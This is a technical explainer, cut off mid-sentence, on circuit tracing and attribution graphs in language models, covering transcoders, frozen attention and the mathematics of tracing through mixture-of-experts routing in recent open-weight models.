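# Circuit tracing in language models with expert routing, long-context attention and multimodal input

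## How circuit tracing works and what it holds fixed

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular next word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which a neural network turns input into output. A researcher replaces the least readable parts of the model with a substitute made of interpretable pieces, runs a single prompt, and draws a graph of how much each piece contributed to later pieces and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, sets out the method and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a later open-source version that runs on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

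The contributions in such a graph add up exactly, but only because the method treats several of the model's operations as constants. The choice of constants determines what a graph can explain and which models the method suits.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers or close relatives. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. That vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A standard layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. With x for the residual stream at one position, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*,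 write a layer as two additions, which in simplified form are:

x′ = x + Σₕ attnₕ(x, earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The sum is over attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

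Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers wrote, and we can ask how much each contributed. The difficulty is that layers compute what they add partly with nonlinear functions. An attention head works in two steps. It computes an attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position reads from each earlier position, and then adds a transformed copy of what it read. Researchers call the first step the QK circuit (for "query" and "key") and the second the OV circuit ("output" and "value"). The QK step is nonlinear, but the OV step is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output. The feed-forward layer has no similar split, because it passes its input through thousands of nonlinear neurons at once. The model also normalises vectors by dividing them by a measure of their size, which is nonlinear too.

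### From neurons to transcoders

Researchers moved away from building explanations out of feed-forward neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is a direction in the network's vector space that is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one concept.

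Their smallest example shows why a network could get away with this. Take two features, each either 0 or 1, and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A reader that takes a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second goes wrong only when both features are on, since they then cancel to zero. If each is on independently 1% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. The best purely linear reader, by contrast, never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. So rare features can share space cheaply, provided that something nonlinear reads them out. (Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features sit on perpendicular directions halfway between two neurons, both neurons respond to both features and nothing overlaps.)

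The first widely used remedy was the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector h from inside the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a much larger stock, often 32 times as many as h has dimensions:

z = σ(E h + b),  ĥ = D z + c

The encoder matrix E and the function σ, which sets small or negative values to zero, produce the feature activations z. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for having many features active. The learned features often look meaningful to a human reader, but autoencoders can score well on the usual tests without being fully trained. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders with some of their weights left at or near random starting values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

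A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network but not its computation. To trace the effect of one autoencoder feature on a later one, a researcher must still go through the feed-forward layer between them, and the strength of that connection depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. That observation is not enough to tell whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish surname feature has this effect on other prompts.

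Their answer was the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that learns to predict the feed-forward layer's output from its input:

z = ReLU(E x + b),  TC(x) = D z + c

The formula looks the same as the autoencoder's, and ReLU is simply the function that turns negative numbers into zero. What differs is the target. Training now minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus the sparsity penalty, so the features stand in for the layer's computation. The payoff comes when one feature feeds another in a later layer. Along the residual stream, feature i contributes

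zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of feature j, where dᵢ is the decoder vector of the first and eⱼ the encoder vector of the second. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt, and the dot product is a fixed property of the trained transcoders. In a blind reading of 50 features from each kind of dictionary, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. How well transcoders imitate the layer is less settled. Shi and colleagues note that the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse than autoencoders at six layers of the 2-billion-parameter version, and that each group may simply have tuned its favoured method better.

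Ameisen and colleagues use a further variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),  ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of the feed-forward output y(ℓ). The training loss sums ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² over layers and adds a sparsity penalty λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ) over features, where dᵢ concatenates all of feature i's decoder vectors.

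Cross-layer transcoders are used because models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and a separate transcoder at each layer has to learn the same feature repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The graphs are shorter but may be less faithful to the model, since the original network did perform those repeated steps, or something like them. Training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes an estimated 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model takes an estimated 3,800 hours.

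### From one prompt to a graph

A researcher can replace every feed-forward layer with a trained cross-layer transcoder and keep the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. It is only a rough copy of the original, because small errors at one layer disturb the next and make it drift from the original.

For each prompt, researchers build a closer approximation of the original model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the gap y − ŷ between the true and reconstructed feed-forward output at every layer and token position. The local model freezes the patterns and denominators, treating them as constants at their recorded values, and adds the gaps back as constants too. It therefore matches the original's activations and logits exactly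 on this prompt. Because this match holds by construction, it is no evidence that the substitute works the way the original does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the related point that a circuit found this way may cover only part of the model's mechanism.

The attribution graph is a picture of the local model. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits, and the error nodes, which are the recorded gaps. An error node has outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so it enters the graph as an unexplained source. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

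A(s→t) = aₛ × Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) eₜ, summed over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads

The weight of an edge is the source's activation times its decoder vector, multiplied by J and then by the target's encoder vector. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that records how a small change in the residual stream at one place affects it at another. It is called a frozen Jacobian because the calculation blocks every path through a nonlinearity. J is then a sum over the remaining paths. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which changes nothing, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies by the frozen attention weight and the head's fixed OV matrix. For a token or error node, the embedding or error vector replaces the activation times the decoder vector. The software runs one backward pass from each target to compute all its incoming edges at once.

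In an invented example, a target feature has an input of 3.2 on some prompt. An earlier feature with activation 4 has a weight of 0.5 to the target, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. One token contributes 0.9 directly, and an error node contributes 0.3. The three edges sum to the full 3.2. The feature therefore provides 62.5% of the input, the token about 28%, and the error node, which nobody can interpret, about 9%.

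Suppose the weight of 0.5 runs through one attention head, which reads from the earlier position with an attention weight of 0.5, and the rest of the path multiplies by 1. If the attention weight had been 0.25, the feature would have contributed 1.0 and the target's input would have been 2.2. The graph shows what information moved but not why, because it has no edge for whatever set the attention weight. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph shows the earlier token "Sally" promoting the answer "Sally". It omits the interesting part, that attention picked out "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts of this kind. Attributing the attention scores themselves requires additional methods.

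A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges so that each node's inputs sum to 1, giving a matrix A. The series A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, gives the total influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This cuts the nodes roughly tenfold and the edges about 500-fold. A person still has to label the surviving features from the texts that activate them most and group similar ones, which is slow and partly a matter of judgment.

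The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The finished graph for this prompt has three main routes, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each route runs through features that promote that word's initial, then through features that promote "DAG".

Such a graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features change as the graph implies. When Haiku adds 36 and 59 and they reverse the features for a final digit of 6, it answers 98, as if the final digits had been 9 and 9. When they reverse the features for the 9, it answers 91, although by the same logic it should answer 92. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. A harder test applies the same disturbance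 to the local replacement model and to the original. One layer later, the two responses point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grow considerably from layer to layer. These experiments also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they cannot reveal errors caused by fixing them.

### How much of the model the graph captures

The crudest measure is whether the plain replacement model, without error corrections or freezing, picks the same next token as the original model. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, it did so on 50% of test prompts. The test set included only prompts that the original model gets right with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easy cases. That transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token.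 The 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active.

Two softer scores apply to the graphs. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's incoming edges that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of paths from input to output "that proceed entirely through feature nodes", with each path weighted by its strength.

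In the invented example, the target node alone would have a completeness of about 0.91. The two scores diverge over longer chains. If every feature in a chain got a tenth of its input from errors and the rest from the feature before it, completeness would stay at 0.9 at any length, but the replacement score would fall to 0.81 after two steps and 0.48 after seven.

In the published comparison, the cross-layer transcoder's graph for a prompt taken from a patent office text had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features reached 0.78 and 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the gap in replacement score, since on the Copenhagen prompt the average path was 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer one. These figures come from single prompts, but over a set of 260 prompts, moving from per-layer to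 cross-layer transcoders again brought the largest improvement. Pruning lowers the scores because pruned nodes count as errors. One acronym graph had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the default 55.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores near 0.8 and completeness near 0.95 with open cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are small models, and nothing suggests that the prompts match, so the higher scores do not show that the method is better. Prompt length matters too. The study of turn-averaged autoencoders found that both scores rose as conversations got longer, but it does not explain why. The same score names can also refer to different quantities. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the versions from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Those versions count only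 the features that a user has grouped into a smaller graph.

The case against using neurons has weakened since 2025. Ameisen and colleagues had also built graphs from raw neurons, with weak activations set to zero, and found that they did much worse than both kinds of transcoder on every metric. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B and first got the same result. They then trained a single linear map on the output of the strongest neurons. With this map, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately. Across 13 public transcoders, about half of the feature activity in late layers came from features that nearly copy one neuron, and the other features varied more from one training run to the next. Neuron graphs still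 had lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders, and neurons almost never isolated specific two-word phrases, which transcoder features did about three-quarters of the time. Despite these weaknesses, neurons look like a workable unit that takes less compute, at least in late layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons or per-layer transcoders can replace the cross-layer transcoder without changing the other steps.

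### What has to be linear or frozen

The edges into a feature sum to its input, as they did in the example, only if all of the following hold on the prompt being studied.

1. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so that contributions from different sources simply sum.
2. The feed-forward layer's output at a position depends only on the residual stream at that position, so that a substitute reading one position at a time can imitate it.
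3. The substitute reads and writes through fixed encoder and decoder vectors. Its only nonlinearity is each feature's own activation function, and attribution stops at the input to that function.
4. Information passes between positions only through attention heads, and each head's OV step is linear.
5. The attention patterns are frozen.
6. The normalisation denominators are frozen, including the one before the logits.
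7. The error terms are constants, one vector for each layer and position, with no causes of their own in the graph.
8. The map from the final residual stream to the logits is linear.

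## What frontier models are built from and which have been traced

The eight conditions above describe a plain transformer, but few of the strongest downloadable models still are one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 13 leading entries by open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) on Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers blind. Eleven of the 13 have expert layers, also called mixture-of-experts layers. The two exceptions are Google's own Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B. An expert layer replaces the single feed-forward network of an ordinary layer with many small ones and runs only a few of them on each token.

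### The architectures that developers publish

The table below gives each model's total parameters (all the numbers learned in training) and active parameters (those used to process any one token). A router, a small linear map, scores the experts for each token and picks the top few. Some models add a shared expert that runs on every token. A recurrent layer carries past context in a fixed-size state instead of attending to every earlier token. A hybrid model mixes recurrent layers with ordinary attention.

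The figures come from the developers. Google DeepMind published a report and a model card, the information page that accompanies a model download. The gpt-oss figures are from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). DeepSeek (2026) describes a preview of its V4 series in a technical report, and Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists its architectures in model cards. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, announced Kimi K3 in a launch post and then published a model card for it (Kimi, 2026).

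| Model | Parameters, total / active | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Attention | Recurrent layers | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2B / 3.8B | 128, plus 1 shared | 8 | Five layers with a 1,024-token window, then one that covers the whole context | None | Text, images |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20B | 32 | 4 | Layers alternate between a 128-token window and the whole context | None | Text |
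| gpt-oss-120b | about 120B | 128 | 4 | As in gpt-oss-20b | None | Text |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | 256, plus 1 shared | 8 | Gated attention in 10 of 40 layers | Gated DeltaNet in 30 of 40 layers | Text, images |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B / 17B | 512, plus 1 shared | 10 | Gated attention in 15 of 60 layers | Gated DeltaNet in 45 of 60 layers | Text, images |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284B / 13B | 256, plus 1 shared | 6 | Compressed attention, which merges 4 tokens into one entry in some layers and 128 in others | None | Text |
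| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6T / 49B | 384, plus 1 shared | 6 | As in V4-Flash | None | Text |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 896, plus 2 shared | 16 | Gated latent attention in 24 of 93 layers | Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of 93 layers | Text, images |

For gpt-oss, the table gives only the rounded parameter total in each model's name. The Qwen3.5 design also continues in its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A user's post on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, *Architectural Comparison*, gives the same architecture figures for the newer model.

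The larger models run a smaller share of their experts on each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses 8 of its 128 routed experts, or about 6%, whereas DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 both use less than 2%. Gemma also has a shared expert, which is an ordinary dense network. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that this shared expert is 2,112 neurons wide and each routed expert 704. A token therefore passes through 8 × 704 = 5,632 routed neurons and 2,112 shared ones, so the shared expert supplies 27% of the neurons that run. The same study finds no explicit shared expert in gpt-oss-20b.

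Qwen and Kimi have both made about three-quarters of their layers recurrent, so most layers in those models move information between positions without the standard attention heads that Ameisen and colleagues designed their method for. Three of the families in the table accept images, but none of the listed models accepts audio. Google DeepMind offers audio only in the small dense Gemma 4 models, so no single Gemma 4 model lets a researcher trace both expert routing and speech.

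### Two models that change the residual stream

DeepSeek and Kimi have also altered something more basic, the rule that each layer simply adds its output to the residual stream. DeepSeek V4 keeps four parallel streams, each as wide as the ordinary one, and updates them with what DeepSeek calls manifold-constrained hyper-connections:

X(ℓ+1) = B(ℓ) X(ℓ) + C(ℓ) F(A(ℓ) X(ℓ))

X holds the four streams, and F is the attention or expert layer. A blends the streams into one input for F, and C distributes F's output over the four streams. B remixes the streams' existing contents. It is a 4 × 4 matrix with no negative entries, and each row and column sums to 1. A, B and C all depend partly on the input, so the remixing varies between prompts.

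This breaks the simple sum, but it looks repairable. Suppose a researcher freezes A, B and C at their values on the prompt under study, just as the standard method freezes attention patterns. The output of layer k then reaches the input of a later layer ℓ multiplied by

A(ℓ) B(ℓ−1) … B(k+1) C(k)

This product is a single number because the matrices mix the four streams but not the components within each stream's vector. A feature's direction therefore does not change, and its direct edge to a later feature is the usual edge multiplied by that number. This follows from DeepSeek's equation alone and is not a published result on a traced model. A familiar limitation also applies, since the graph cannot explain why the mixing weights have the values they do.

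Kimi K3 uses a different mechanism, Attention Residuals, which Kimi says selectively retrieves representations from earlier layers "rather than accumulating them uniformly". If the retrieval amounts to a weighted sum of earlier outputs, freezing those weights should work there too.

### What closed developers disclose

Much less is public about the most capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Arena with a rating of 1508, against 1475 for the best open-weight model. Google DeepMind's table includes it for comparison, but has dashes where it lists the open models' types and parameter counts. Those dashes are only weak evidence about what Anthropic has disclosed. Kimi concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

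The same companies sometimes publish architectural details of the models they give away. OpenAI specifies the number of experts in gpt-oss, the rule for weighting their outputs and the width of the attention window. Google DeepMind publishes similar details for Gemma 4 but calls its Gemini models proprietary. These details can't be assumed to apply to the flagship models, because a company may build its commercial models differently.

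The Arena table also predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. A reasonable guess is that all three use expert layers, since these are common among large open models, but only the developers could confirm this because outsiders cannot download the weights. Any claim that circuit tracing does or does not work on "frontier architectures" is therefore made without full knowledge of what those architectures are.

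### The traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The fullest public record of attribution graphs on a commercial model is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a range of the model's behaviours, using the 30-million-feature transcoder.

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the sentence, or it could have worked out Texas first and then its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which joined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they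 instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, mostly when the replacement was not a US state. Still, the California result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence.

Another case concerns planning. Asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" traced back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed those features and injected one for "green" at each token position in turn, and the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In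 the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

Lindsey and colleagues call these published successes a biased sample, and estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of their interventions are also stronger evidence than others. The researchers hold activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer agrees with the graph's direct edges by construction. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answers, as in the Sacramento case.

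This evidence does not settle whether Haiku has expert layers. Lindsey and colleagues describe the models they study as having two basic components, MLP layers and attention layers, which is too general to count as a disclosure that Haiku has no experts. The method produced usable graphs, but it could have done so with expert layers too, because a transcoder needs only a layer's input and output at each position. We also cannot infer from graphs of a 2024 model what Anthropic has built since.

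### What outsiders can check

A researcher needs the model's weights and the trained transcoder to recompute one of Haiku's graphs, and Anthropic has both. Someone who uses Haiku through Anthropic's service gets only the text of its answers, so they can confirm that it answers "Austin" but can't trace how it reached that answer.

Anthropic published the interactive graphs and examples of the texts that activate each feature. Readers can use these to dispute a label or argue that the researchers grouped features too generously, but they cannot rerun the Sacramento experiment, train a second transcoder to see whether the same features come back, or find out what went wrong on the other three-quarters of prompts. The findings therefore rest on one company's account of its own model, though this does not make them doubtful.

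Open weights remove that obstacle. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons and transcoders, which had one author at Anthropic and one in its fellowship programme, includes a graph for Google's Gemma 3 27B. An earlier experiment had made the model express distress by giving it impossible arithmetic puzzles and repeatedly rejecting its answers, and they condensed this into one short prompt. They built the graph from ordinary neurons and used a Claude model to pick out those related to apology and distress. The graph needs no trained dictionary, so anyone with the published weights and enough computing power can try it. Gemma 3 27B is a dense model, though, so the result provides no evidence about expert routing.

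Outside researchers' work on the models in the table is at an earlier stage. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a small transcoder for each expert in one of the 30 layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They released their code and settings and recorded the exact model version, so another group can repeat the work. They did not build an attribution graph, and they have not tested whether people can interpret the features or whether substituting the transcoders preserves the model's behaviour.

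Computing power also limits which models can be traced. Gemma 4 26B-A4B takes up 52 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and about 16 in a compressed version, so it fits on a single data-centre GPU. Kimi recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators just to run Kimi K3, and training a transcoder on it would take additional computation. Even gpt-oss-20b, the smallest model in the table, is larger than the models that the open-source circuit-tracer handles.

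## Expert routing as a mathematical function

Like the feed-forward network it replaces, an expert layer works on one token position at a time. It is harder to trace because a tiny change in its input can switch off one small network and switch on another, changing the output abruptly. Circuit tracing can avoid this problem by treating the router's choice as a constant, as it already does with attention patterns. The layer's equations show how much of its behaviour this approach captures.

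### From router scores to the layer's output

Let x be the residual stream at one position. Each expert i has its own small network fᵢ, a router vector wᵢ and a bias bᵢ. In slightly different notation, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, define the layer as

rᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

S = the k experts with the highest scores rᵢ

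gᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ), summed over the experts j in S

y = Σᵢ gᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in S

The third line, the softmax function, gives each selected expert a positive routing weight gᵢ, and these weights sum to 1. A shared expert has no router score, and its output is added directly to y. *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, runs 4 shared experts on every token alongside 4 of its 60 routed experts.

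Suppose a hypothetical layer has three experts, A, B and C, and runs the two with the highest scores. On some token they score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.95, so A and B run. A softmax over those two scores gives A a weight of exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)) = 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) = 0.731 and B a weight of 0.269. C contributes nothing, although the routing margin between B and C is only 0.05.

Definitions differ in how they normalise the weights. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applies the softmax to all the experts before selecting the top k, and does not rescale the weights afterwards. A and B would then get 0.582 and 0.214, and the remaining 0.204 would go unused. C's score affects the output in this version even when C does not run, because it is part of the softmax denominator, whereas in the renormalised version it has no effect until C overtakes B.

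Inside each expert, recent models usually use a gated design. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, writes it as

fᵢ(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where each expert has its own three matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is usually a smooth relative of ReLU. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 512 neurons in each of its 256 routed experts and another 512 in its shared expert. Shabalin and Piotrowski put the total at 131,584 per layer. With eight routed experts running, a single token uses 4,608 of them, or 3.5%.

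### Three kinds of nonlinearity

The selection S is discrete, so it stays constant over a region of inputs and then changes abruptly. The routing weights vary smoothly with the scores while the same experts run. Routing does not introduce the activation function σ inside each expert, since a dense feed-forward layer has one too.

In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) study a simplified layer that runs only the highest-scoring expert and does not multiply its output by a weight. This removes the smooth part of the routing and leaves only the selection and the activation function.

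Gated neurons are more nonlinear than the ReLU units in a transcoder. Each one multiplies σ(p) by q, where p and q are linear readings of x. When p is large and positive, σ(p) is close to p, so the neuron computes roughly p × q, and doubling x about quadruples its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that a strongly active neuron still responds mainly to one input direction, which is the sum of its two reading vectors when q is positive and their difference when q is negative.

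### The derivative while the same experts run

An attribution graph uses derivatives, so we need the layer's Jacobian. Tran Huu and colleagues show that the router divides the input space into regions, each with a fixed set of k experts, and that the layer is smooth inside each region if the experts are smooth. Experts B and C have equal router scores where (w_B − w_C) · x = b_C − b_B, so the boundaries between regions are pieces of hyperplanes.

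Inside a region, the product rule gives

∂y/∂x = Σᵢ gᵢ ∂fᵢ/∂x + Σᵢ fᵢ (∂gᵢ/∂x)ᵀ

To find the derivative of the weights, take the logarithm of the softmax, log gᵢ = rᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(rⱼ), and differentiate. The result is

∂gᵢ/∂x = gᵢ (wᵢ − w̄), where w̄ = Σⱼ gⱼ wⱼ

so the full Jacobian is

∂y/∂x = Σᵢ gᵢ ∂fᵢ/∂x + Σᵢ gᵢ fᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ

plus ∂f₀/∂x if there is a shared expert f₀. The first sum is the weighted average of the experts' own Jacobians. The second comes from the change in the weights. (If the model does not renormalise, the same formula holds with w̄ averaged over all the experts.)

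With two experts running, the second sum simplifies to

g_A g_B (f_A − f_B)(w_A − w_B)ᵀ

Moving x in the direction w_A − w_B shifts weight from B to A, so the output moves towards A's. In the invented layer, g_A g_B is 0.197. The term is small if one expert has nearly all the weight or if the two outputs are similar. It responds to at most k − 1 directions of x, however wide the residual stream is.

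### The jump at a routing boundary

None of this covers what happens when the selection changes. Suppose x sits exactly on the boundary where B and C tie for the last place. On one side B runs, and on the other C runs. Their scores are equal there, so the softmax denominator is the same on both sides, and so is the weight of every other expert. The only difference is that f_C replaces f_B:

jump = g × (f_C(x) − f_B(x))

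Here g is the weight that B has just before the swap and C has just after it. Because it belongs to the lowest-scoring of the k selected experts, g can't exceed 1/k. It is at most 12.5% when eight experts run, and 100% in a top-1 layer. The jump disappears only if the two experts give the same output at that point.

If C's score rises by 0.1, to 1.05, and the scores of A and B stay the same, C displaces B and the weights become 0.721 for A and 0.279 for C. Suppose the experts' outputs along the direction that a later feature reads are 1 for A, 2 for B and −2 for C. The table compares the effect on that feature in this layer with the effect under a softmax over all three experts, like the one attention applies over earlier positions.

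| C's score | Top-2 weights (A, B, C) | Top-2 output | Full softmax weights (A, B, C) | Full softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | 1.269 | 0.582, 0.214, 0.204 | 0.603 |
| 1.05 | 0.721, 0, 0.279 | 0.163 | 0.570, 0.210, 0.220 | 0.548 |

The top-2 output falls by 1.106, about 20 times as much as the full softmax output does. Nearly all of this fall is the jump at the tie, 0.269 × (−2 − 2) = −1.076. The output is constant before the tie, and C's growing weight lowers it by another 0.030 afterward.

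Softmax attention has no such boundary because every earlier position keeps some weight. ReLU's slope changes from 0 to 1 at an input of zero, but its output does not jump. In *ReMoE*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024) illustrate the difference with a router that runs one of two experts. If the softmax weights move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the routed weights jump from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). A router that used ReLU would switch experts only when their weights are near zero, for instance from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01).

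Circuit tracing already handles the jump that occurs when a JumpReLU feature in a cross-layer transcoder turns on and goes straight from zero to its threshold value. This jump adds a single feature with a known direction, whereas a routing change replaces one network of several hundred neurons with another.

The top-1 output can jump even when the router is smooth. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an example with two experts, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. When the router's weights are both close to a half, the full mixture stays near 0 and changes gradually with the router's parameter. The top-1 output flips between +1 and −1, because top-1 selection uses only the expert with the larger weight, however small the difference.

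Tran Huu and colleagues looked for the jump in a four-layer image model that runs four of the 32 experts in each layer. They picked an input with a large gap at its nearest boundary and moved it across in ever smaller steps. The difference in output did not shrink to zero. This confirms the jump but does not show how big it usually is, because they chose a point with a large gap. The jump vanished when they let experts that narrowly miss selection fade in gradually, but that changes the function the model computes, so it doesn't help trace the original model.

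### How close a token is to a boundary

The routing margin is a difference between scores, and dividing it by the length of the difference between the two router vectors gives the distance from x to the boundary in the residual stream. With a margin of 0.05 and a length of 0.5, x is 0.1 away from the boundary between B and C. Another pair of experts may have a nearer boundary despite a larger margin, if the difference between their router vectors is long enough.

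Tran Huu and colleagues also study how increasing random noise in x affects the selection. By the time the noise's standard deviation equals the distance to the nearest boundary, there is at least a 32% chance that the selection has changed at least once. They prove that the first crossing almost always happens where exactly two experts tie, the case the jump formula covers. They caution that structured disturbances may behave differently from noise, and suppressing a feature is a structured disturbance.

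The theory does not establish how often real tokens are close to a boundary. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) assumes that the share of inputs within a given distance of a boundary is proportional to that distance. Without an assumption like this, a slight change to the router could change which experts are selected for a substantial share of inputs.

### What freezing the routing keeps and discards

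Frozen routing holds both the selected experts and their weights at the values they had on the prompt under study. Marking those recorded values with a star, the layer becomes

y(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ* fᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in S*

plus any shared expert. On the prompt itself this gives exactly the original output. Its Jacobian is Σᵢ gᵢ* ∂fᵢ/∂x, the first of the two sums above. Freezing discards the sum that came from changing weights, and it also removes the boundaries, since A and B keep running however far x moves. The frozen layer can show what A and B did, but it can't show why they ran or what C would have done.

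The experts themselves are still nonlinear. As in a dense model, a researcher can replace them with transcoder features or use their neurons as nodes, and stop attribution at each node's input. For a feature s inside expert i, the edge to a later feature t is then

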